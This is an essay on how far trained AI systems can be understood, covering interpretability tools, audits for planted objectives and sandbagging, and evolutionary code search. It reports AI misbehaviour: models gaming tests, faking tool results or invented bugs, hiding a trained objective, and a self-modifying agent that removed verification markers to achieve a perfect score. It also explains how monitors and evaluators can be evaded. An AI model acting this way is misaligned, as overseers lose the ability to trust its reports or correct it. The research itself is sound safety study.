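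Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, return to the point in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say people grow modern AIs instead of crafting them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not how the resulting billions of numbers produce the AI's behaviour, much as someone could have a person's complete DNA sequence and still not know what that person will think. They also repeat the comparison with alchemy, now applying it to companies' plans for making their AI safe. But their advice has changed. Instead of offering a rival design, they ask governments to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere.

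### Networks with few connections

Researchers have tried to build transparency into neural networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary language model design but forced most of the weights to be zero. The team, all at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so training is less likely to create superposition.

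To test whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do it. They froze the other units at their average values, so those units carried no information about the code. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall error.

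One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit is positive for any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end. Freezing everything outside the circuit barely affects performance, but removing the circuit ruins it.

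A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it sits inside another list, by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Knowing this, one can predict that the model will treat a long nested list as a simple one, because a simple list with one opening bracket in ten words or symbols has an average of 0.1, while a nested list with two in forty has only 0.05. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary, non-sparse models of similar ability. Like the rotation test on curve detectors, this checked a prediction that could have failed.

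Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied, partly because these looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. One person working through nine connections a day would need about 3,000 years for a model with ten million, so the researchers suggest automating the work. In more complex tasks, some units still served several functions.

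*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests single weights. The results suggest that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far higher share than in ordinary models. The study also counts the zeros as trivially explained. These zeros are still informative, because a zero weight means that one unit has no direct effect on another. Matthias had complained that nobody can see what is missing from a neural network, but in a sparse model a person can see some of it.

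The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the ordinary model cost $10 million to train, the sparse one would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. For a model of a given size, setting more of its weights to zero makes it easier to read but less capable. Making the model bigger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider the method unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading models.

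The team kept the standard architecture and backpropagation and added one constraint, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that researchers would have to start from scratch. But a company with competitors has no reason to adopt the constraint while it makes training so inefficient. OpenAI suggests getting around this by developing more efficient training methods or by extracting sparse circuits from existing ordinary models.

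### Proof without reading the network

Another possibility is to leave the AI opaque and prove something about its behavior. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Engineers already use it on parts of flight controls, pacemakers and operating systems. Chip makers adopted it more widely after a faulty division circuit cost Intel about $500 million.

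In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to extend this to advanced AI. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, in a form others can check.

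Suppose a neural network proposes doses for an insulin pump. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification sets a lower limit. The pump delivers a dose only if the verifier can prove that blood sugar will stay above that limit. People have to understand the model and the limit, both of which they can write in terms they know, but they don't have to understand how the network chooses doses.

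A patient who has skipped a meal or has a fever may not respond as the model predicts, and can then come to harm even though the proof holds. In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, the AI researcher John Fox wrote that a formal guarantee is "only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions" of use, and every real system meets conditions nobody anticipated. Formal methods are also slow to apply. In CICS, a large business system often cited as a triumph of formal methods, engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the code.

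An insulin pump controls one person's blood sugar, and doctors can say what levels are dangerous. An AI that writes software, gives advice and runs errands for millions of people affects far more than anyone has modeled mathematically. Its specification would also have to define harm in general, which nobody has managed to do.

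## Whether trained networks can be understood afterwards

Proofs of this kind do not explain how the network works internally, and two of the early writers expected that to remain unexplained. Matthias wrote in 2004 that neural networks are "owing to the principles of their architecture, black boxes", and he thought only tests could reveal what a network had learned. Yudkowsky made a weaker claim in 2006, that neural networks "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". Understanding the inside of a single network would refute Matthias, but it would refute Yudkowsky only if it turned out to be easy.

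### Turning a network into a decision tree

When both men wrote, researchers had been translating networks into readable rules for years. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe TREPAN, an algorithm that produces a decision tree from a trained network. It takes advantage of the fact that a network will classify as many cases as anyone cares to give it:

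1. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and replaces the correct answers with the network's answers. The tree has to predict the network, including its mistakes.
2. It picks the branch of the unfinished tree where another question would help most. To do this, it multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 5% disagreement, scores 0.02. One that 10% reach, with 30% disagreement, scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends that one first.
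3. It makes up new cases that would reach this branch and runs the network on them, until it has at least 1,000 cases. Ordinary tree-building programs have only the training data, so they choose the questions deep in a tree on the basis of very few examples.
4. It finds the yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The final question may have the form "are at least two of these three things true?"
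5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the tree has 15 questions or every branch is finished. A branch is finished when TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases there get the same answer.

Craven and Shavlik tried this on four real data sets. The first three columns of figures show each method's accuracy on new cases, and the last shows how often TREPAN's tree gave the same answer as the network, which they call fidelity.

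| Task | Network | Ordinary tree | TREPAN's tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA that switches genes on | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees had about ten questions each. On the protein task, the ordinary tree had 155 questions and was still slightly less accurate. The network had evidently found regularities that the ordinary program missed in the same data, and TREPAN could express many of them in a readable form.

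But a fidelity of 92.4% means that the tree's output differs from the network's in about 1,500 of the 20,000 protein cases. Someone reading the tree to check whether the network is safe learns nothing about those cases, which could be the ones that matter. A bigger tree might be more faithful, but it would also be harder to read, which is why the algorithm limits its size. Another weakness is that TREPAN draws each input of its made-up cases separately. It can therefore combine an age and a blood pressure that no patient has together, and then fit the tree to the network's output for that combination.

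The networks were also small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, and most of their inputs meant something to people, unlike the pixels of an image.

TREPAN never examines the network's weights. Craven and Shavlik counted this as an advantage, because it lets the algorithm work on any opaque system, but it also means that their success is compatible with what Matthias wrote. They used the network's outputs to infer what it had learned, only more systematically than most people do. Other methods of the time did examine individual hidden units and produced rules for them, but according to Craven and Shavlik, the resulting rule sets were typically far too complex to understand. In 2013 MIRI still described rule extraction as fairly primitive and not widely used, though it hoped that safety engineers might one day analyse the extracted rules formally.

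### A dictionary of features

To read a network from the inside, researchers first need units of meaning. Individual hidden units often won't do because of superposition. The most common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the list of numbers *x* that a layer produces and computes a much longer list *f*, from which it then tries to rebuild *x*:

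f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second is a penalty on the sum of the entries in *f*, none of which can be negative, and it pushes most of them to 0. Researchers also fix the lengths of the columns of W_d, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging W_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one candidate feature, and together the columns form a dictionary for the layer.

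In the toy network whose five features pointed to the corners of a pentagon, hidden numbers of (1, 0) could mean that the first feature is present with a strength of 1, or that its two neighbours are each present with a strength of 1.62. Both explanations rebuild *x* perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so the dictionary gives the first. This assumes that few features are present at once, and the dictionary will be wrong whenever the two neighbours really are present.

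The procedure does not label the features, so people or other language models look at the texts that activate a feature most and propose a label. The label is a guess, which researchers can test by changing the feature and seeing what the model does.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This is much better evidence that the feature represents the bridge than a list of matching texts, because it shows that the feature can change what the model writes. It is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, since raising it that far may cause effects that it never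 has otherwise.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists features but doesn't explain how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which introduces a method for following a model's computation on a particular prompt. The researchers train a "replacement model", in which features they can interpret stand in for the ordinary units of every layer. They then run a prompt and hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. With these fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple multiplication. If feature *s* has activity aₛ and the connection from it to feature *t* has weight w, it contributes

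aₛ · w

to the input of *t*. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones, and group features with similar meanings.

In one prompt, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". It could have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, or it could have worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together activate features that favour the word "Austin". A weaker connection also runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

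The graph describes the replacement model, which doesn't always behave like the original, so the researchers tested the explanation on the original model. When they switched off the Texas features and switched on California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". If the model had only memorized a link between two cities, replacing the Texas features should not have changed its answer.

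The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly the successes. Anthropic acknowledged that, even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Each prompt takes a few hours of work. At three hours per prompt, someone who works 1,800 hours a year could study 600 prompts and get satisfying insight from about 150 of them.

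The same research gives a reason not to rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer, although asking for one would take much less work. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one group of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. When the researchers asked it how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

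Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of trouble. The text is more useful than an explanation given afterwards because the model can use the written steps to reach its answer. This advantage may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

### Words that never reach the page

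A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers *h* that every layer reads from and adds to. The researchers measured how a small change to this list at a given layer would alter the list at the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a table *J* for each layer:

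J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Multiplying *h* by *J* and then by W, the table the model uses to choose its next word, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. A high score means that, across many contexts, the current activity would tend to make the model produce that word at some point. Averaging across these contexts removes effects that occur only in one text.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, and partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed *arithmetic* in earlier layers, then *nine*, then *seven*. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed *soccer* just before the answer. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

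These directions account for a small part of the model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder, the first part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation. But swapping that part put the substituted word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. With the strongest lens directions removed, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but it became less accurate on questions that need two steps of silent reasoning. In the most severe version of the test, its accuracy on those questions fell to almost zero.

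The researchers compare their findings with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its contents available to many processes at once. The comparison is disputable, but using the lens for safety doesn't depend on it. Outsiders can also try the technique, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

The lens was most informative in a blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The lens showed words such as *fake* and *fictional* while the model was still reading the emails. The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 such words. After that, the model mentioned a test in 3% of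 runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

By the 3/*n* rule, 180 clean runs would put the rate of blackmail below about 1.7%. That bound would have been correct for the model when it suspected a test, but misleading as a guide to its behaviour otherwise. In the great majority of the altered runs, however, the model refused because blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on its suspicion.

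### Teams that searched for a planted objective

The people who ran the blackmail test knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a problem without knowing in advance what it was.

Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. To give a model a hidden objective, Marks and colleagues first trained it on invented documents which claimed that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy some of these preferences, and it began to satisfy the others too, even though it had not been rewarded for doing so. This showed that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just the specific behaviours it was rewarded for. Finally, they trained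 it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that it might behave in a worrying way. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data. All three found the objective, using sparse features, attempts to provoke the model into revealing the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

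Three teams found the planted objective without knowing it in advance, which was a real success. But the result doesn't show how much analyzing features contributed, because those teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth team, which failed, had neither. Planting the objective had also left thousands of documents about reward models in the training data. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents, which would make searching the data less useful.

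*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later contest that went less well for the searchers. One team prepared five models, some of which performed below their real ability on certain tests. The other team could not reliably identify these models, even with access to their internals. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct solution to a task, the underperforming models showed their full ability. This helps a developer learn what a model can do without understanding how the model hides it. However, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

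### Examining models before release

Anthropic has analysed the internal workings of models that it went on to sell. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the model, during training, would work out the correct answer to a mathematics problem and then repeatedly write down a different one, apparently because training had rewarded the wrong answer by mistake. Researchers found that features associated with panic and frustration were active at the time. Even if one rejects those labels, the analysis helped to distinguish an internal conflict from an arithmetic error.

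Gurnee and colleagues later applied the J-lens to transcripts from the audit of the same model. In one, the model had to find a bug in the core of an operating system. It failed, and decided to add a bug of its own and present it as a discovery. The lens showed *panic* at the comma where the model's reasoning changed direction, and *fake* at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another transcript, a tool returned a wrong value and the model silently substituted the right one. The lens showed *secret* immediately after the wrong value.

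The lens helped to interpret a transcript from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. An auditor had given the model fabricated search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. The lens showed *fake*, *injection* and *fraud* while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it left them out because it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. Someone who read only the transcript might conclude that the model had overlooked them.

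In all these cases, people already had a suspicious transcript and used internal analysis to explain it. Searching millions of ordinary conversations for a problem nobody has noticed is harder, because a word like *fake* must also come up in many harmless ones, such as a discussion of a novel. Gurnee and colleagues did find more direct signs in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. On ordinary prompts, the lens showed *reward* and *bias* in a model trained to get high scores from reward models, and *secretly* and *trick* in one that tended to write malicious code.

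### What the methods miss

All these methods leave much of the network unexplained. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. The J-lens accounts for no more than 10% in any layer, and it only has directions for words that are single entries in the model's vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to detect what is there.

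Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass the words the lens reports, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. This would be a serious gap in what the lens can detect, because training makes behaviours practised.

It is also uncertain whether the features belong to the network or to the method used to find them. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained several dictionaries on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the dictionaries' random starting weights. Only about 30% of the features turned up in all of them. The other 70% aren't necessarily meaningless, since two good maps of a city can divide it into different districts, but no one dictionary can be called the list of what the network contains. More troublingly, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) reported that dictionaries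 trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced features that scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as those from trained networks. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence by itself that a feature reflects something the network learned. The Dallas experiment is much stronger evidence because it tested a prediction about what a specific change would do.

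Even when sparse features are useful, simpler tools may work at least as well. One such tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity, trained on labelled examples to detect one property. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that linear probes recognized harmful requests better than sparse features did, especially in kinds of conversation absent from the training examples. As a result, the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found no consistent advantage for sparse features over probes across 113 datasets.

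But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so nobody could have trained one to detect an interest in pleasing reward models without already suspecting it. The negative results are therefore strong evidence against using dictionaries to detect known problems, but weaker evidence against using them to discover unknown ones, which is what the auditing teams had to do.

Some critics doubt that researchers will ever understand a large model completely. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that it may be impossible to compress billions of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that a decade of effort had produced little of practical use. They recommend studying large-scale patterns of activity instead of tracing mechanisms from the bottom up. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote that year that interpretability would not reliably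 detect deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful, and in April 2025 he set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

The critics are persuasive that a complete explanation may be out of reach, because a model that has learned from a large part of human writing may not have a short one. Their argument is weaker against partial explanations. Researchers don't need to know how Claude stores the rules of French grammar to find out whether it has recognized that it is being tested.

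### What more effort can achieve

Matthias's claim is false as he stated it. Researchers have looked at information inside trained networks, changed it, and correctly predicted how the output would change. They still had to run the network on many inputs to find out what each direction means, and Matthias could raise this as an objection. But biologists also have to experiment to find out what a gene does, and we don't conclude that they can't see inside the cell. Nothing in a neural network's architecture prevents this kind of knowledge.

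He was closer to the truth when he said that nobody can see what a network does not contain. If the lens shows *nine* and then *seven*, and swapping their directions changes the answer, we have good evidence that the model was calculating. If the lens never shows *blackmail*, we have learned much less, because the lens misses most of the model's activity. This is a serious problem for safety, because current methods can reveal that a model has a bad objective but can't rule one out.

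Yudkowsky's more cautious claim has held up. Almost twenty years after he wrote it, well-funded researchers with full access to a model usually couldn't explain even part of what it did with a single sentence, and when they could, it took them hours. Automation may reduce that time considerably, but models keep changing, and researchers have to build a new dictionary for each one.

So how opaque a neural network remains depends on what people want to know about it as well as how much effort they put into studying it. With today's tools, they can often find out whether a model treats a particular scenario as a test, and they can sometimes discover an objective that somebody has planted. They don't know how to check a large model for every objective they wouldn't want it to have, and it isn't clear that more of the same work would make this possible.

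## Evolutionary search guided by language models

Since 2023, language models that write code have changed evolutionary search over programs. Genetic programming changes programs at random, whereas in the newer method a language model reads a program and proposes an edit to its source code. An automatic evaluator scores the result, and the better programs remain available for further edits. The resulting code can be quite ordinary, although the trained network that writes it is hard to read.

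Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, evolved one Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using millions of suggestions from a fairly small model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, May 2025) describes its successor, which can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions.

### How AlphaEvolve works

1. A person writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change.
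2. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration. It puts them into a prompt together with their scores and any background the person has provided.
3. A language model replies with edits, each of which gives a passage of the existing code and its replacement. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
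4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program. It starts with easy tests, and only promising programs go on to the expensive ones.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which preserves a variety of good programs as well as the best one. The loop then returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, or square tables, of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. Some methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when the entries are themselves blocks, so people can't use them repeatedly on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method does work on blocks, so its saving over Strassen's grows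 with the size of the matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds take 48⁵, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 282 million.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices. The program began as a standard gradient-based search, and 15 mutations changed its starting values, added random noise and introduced new penalties. It may be hard to say why each change helped, but the result can be checked without knowing this. The evaluator rounds the numbers in each proposed method to whole or half numbers, so anyone can use algebra to confirm that the method with 48 products gives exactly the right answer.

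By 2026 Google had made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, as Tamulevičius, one of its engineers, announced. There were also several open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy during a run. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open system equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It is difficult to rank them, because the results depend heavily on the task, the starting program and the language model, as Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*

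### The forecast of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already considered evolution in which an AI thinks about each mutation, and he expected it to be a passing phase. He called directed evolution "a tool of infant AIs", which have so little intelligence that they need many nearly blind attempts. He thought a mature AI given a thousand new processors would do better to use them all for its own thinking than to breed a hundred copies of itself.

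He was right that intelligent mutations are valuable when each test takes a lot of computing. FunSearch made millions of attempts, so each test had to take no more than about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve makes only thousands, so each test can use around 100 hours of computing. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve's results improved when they used stronger language models.

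So far, however, evolution has remained important. AlphaEvolve uses it on programs much larger than a sorting routine, which was the largest thing Yudkowsky could imagine a mature AI using evolution for. When the researchers turned evolution off and had the model always start from the same initial program, the results were considerably worse on both problems they tried.

It is less clear how much the evolution contributes in general. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of four open systems, each with 100 steps. The best program at the end was typically only four to six edits away from the starting program, and most of the other attempts produced nothing useful. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, so even language models had a limited ability to predict which changes would help. The researchers also took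 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their constants with a standard optimizer. After 24 trials each, 13 of them did at least as well as the final winner of their run, so the later part of those runs had apparently achieved little that ordinary tuning could not.

Yudkowsky gave no date, and he could reply that today's models are still at an early stage. His forecast would come true if later models wrote the best program at the first attempt. Whether it comes true also depends partly on what counts as evolutionary search. The more thought goes into each mutation, the more the process resembles an engineer trying out several versions of a design, which he expected to continue.

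### Readable code that experts struggled to follow

Google uses an evolved formula to decide which machine in its data centres should run a job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The other two add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 only if *c* and *m* are equal, so they favour machines on which the job would take the same share of the free processors as of the free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.4, because *c* and *m* are both 0.2. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. Choosing that machine would leave it with a lot of free memory and few free processors to use it.

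According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. They preferred it to a network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could interpret and debug it. The reader still can't tell from the formula why these four equally weighted terms suit Google's jobs so well.

Unlike Koza's spiral formula, code from language models comes with names and comments, because the models learned from code written by people. In the matrix search, for example, one edit reduces the starting values and adds a comment saying that this should encourage solutions with fewer multiplications. The comment makes the edit much easier to follow, but it is the model's own explanation, and the evaluator tested only the program's results.

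*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) examined how readable such programs are. In the bin-packing problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin while using as few bins as possible. FunSearch had evolved rules for this problem, and its developers had said its programs tended to be interpretable.

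One rule is for items of sizes 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. It is a chain of 11 cases that set a bin's priority according to the space the item would leave. Herrmann and Pallez worked out that it amounts to a simpler rule. If the item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, the rule chooses roughly the tightest fit. Otherwise it chooses the first bin that would have more than 21 left, or opens a new bin if there is none. It avoids gaps in between because hardly any later item could fill them. Ten lines of the code do nothing, a small example of the padding found in older evolved programs. On long lists of items, the rule used about 2% fewer bins than the usual method of choosing the fullest bin with room, but it did worse with fewer than 90 items.

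A second rule, for another mix of sizes, is only a few lines long but much harder to understand. It first computes

(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³

where *s* is the size of the item, *b* is the free space in the bin and *c* is the largest free space in any bin. It reverses the sign unless the item fits exactly. Then it subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the computer's list. At that point, Herrmann and Pallez write, they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone, and they needed several sets of experiments to find out what it did.

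Two specialists who examined a few rules produced by FunSearch conclude that the rules are "human-readable" but "remain largely opaque even to domain experts". They also designed a rule with two adjustable numbers that was simpler, worked better and suited a wider range of cases. Their judgement is not a measurement across many readers, and FunSearch used a weaker model than AlphaEvolve. But their findings are strong evidence that short, syntactically clear code can be opaque, and that the opacity may be unnecessary.

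There is less evidence about long programs. In the mathematical runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program typically grew by a third, and the number of constants in it by 70%. The competitive-programming solutions began much larger and stayed about the same size. Neither showed runaway growth within 100 steps, although size is only a rough guide to how hard a program is to understand. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code written by language models in general, cites a comparison in which such code was shorter than the reference solutions but more complicated.

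Reading a program also doesn't reveal why the model proposed it, and finding that out would require studying the model itself. This makes little difference for a formula like the one in Google's data centres, because reading the formula shows everything it can do. It could matter for a program of 50,000 lines. A language model with an unwanted objective might be able to make a flaw look harmless, whereas random mutation can only introduce flaws by chance.

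### An agent that rewrites its own code

The next step is to let a search modify the program that makes the modifications. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, because in practice it is usually impossible to prove that a change to such a system will help.

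Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model's weights never change, so all the evolution takes place in the readable part. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system does the following:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive has some chance, so a temporary loss of performance doesn't end a line of descent.
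2. The parent analyses records of its own performance on a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the success rate on the complete benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had reached 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search. The search may have partly selected agents for their luck on those 50 tasks, which would explain the lower figure on the complete benchmark.

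Most of the improvement seems to be real, however. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks when run in that agent's code, compared with 19% in the first agent's code. The changes also make sense to a programmer. One let the agent replace a piece of text that occurred exactly once in a file, instead of rewriting the whole file. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and choose the best attempt.

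The researchers ran all agents in isolated environments, called sandboxes, with time limits and limited network access. Agents could change only their own Python code, not the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive, much as Lenat had protected part of Eurisko. The archive recorded every change for later inspection, and the researchers monitored the agents and did not deploy them. They found no evidence of malicious behaviour. But no person had to approve a change before the resulting agent could make the next one. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could make any misalignment worse. They also warn that the code could become too complex to interpret.

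### The variant that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to correct a fault in the agents. When a conversation became very long, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call instead of calling the tool. In one case, it reported that it had run six tests and all had passed, though it hadn't run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. A model that imitated a record of tool use would copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for them in the model's own text. Each agent attempted three tasks. It could score up to 1 point for avoiding false reports, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

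One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had developed, among other things, ways to recognize false reports and remove them from the output. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications because it had stopped putting the markers in the record, despite instructions not to change them. The checker found no markers in the model's text and so counted no false reports, but the underlying fault remained. Selection by score alone would have favored this agent over the one that had partly solved the problem.

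The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents while the agents modified themselves. They report that this sort of cheating happened more often when the program was visible, so hiding it reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. The checker was protected, but it relied on markers produced by code that the agents could change. Isolating an evaluator doesn't make it trustworthy if the system being evaluated controls the evidence.

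The edit was readable. It replaced the markers with a tidier way of recording the same information, with the code comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". A reviewer who knew what the markers were for would see the problem immediately, but one who didn't could easily approve the edit as routine tidying. The experiment doesn't show whether the model was trying to evade the check or just preferred the new format, but the score rewarded the change either way.

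### What reviewers gain and what they have to check

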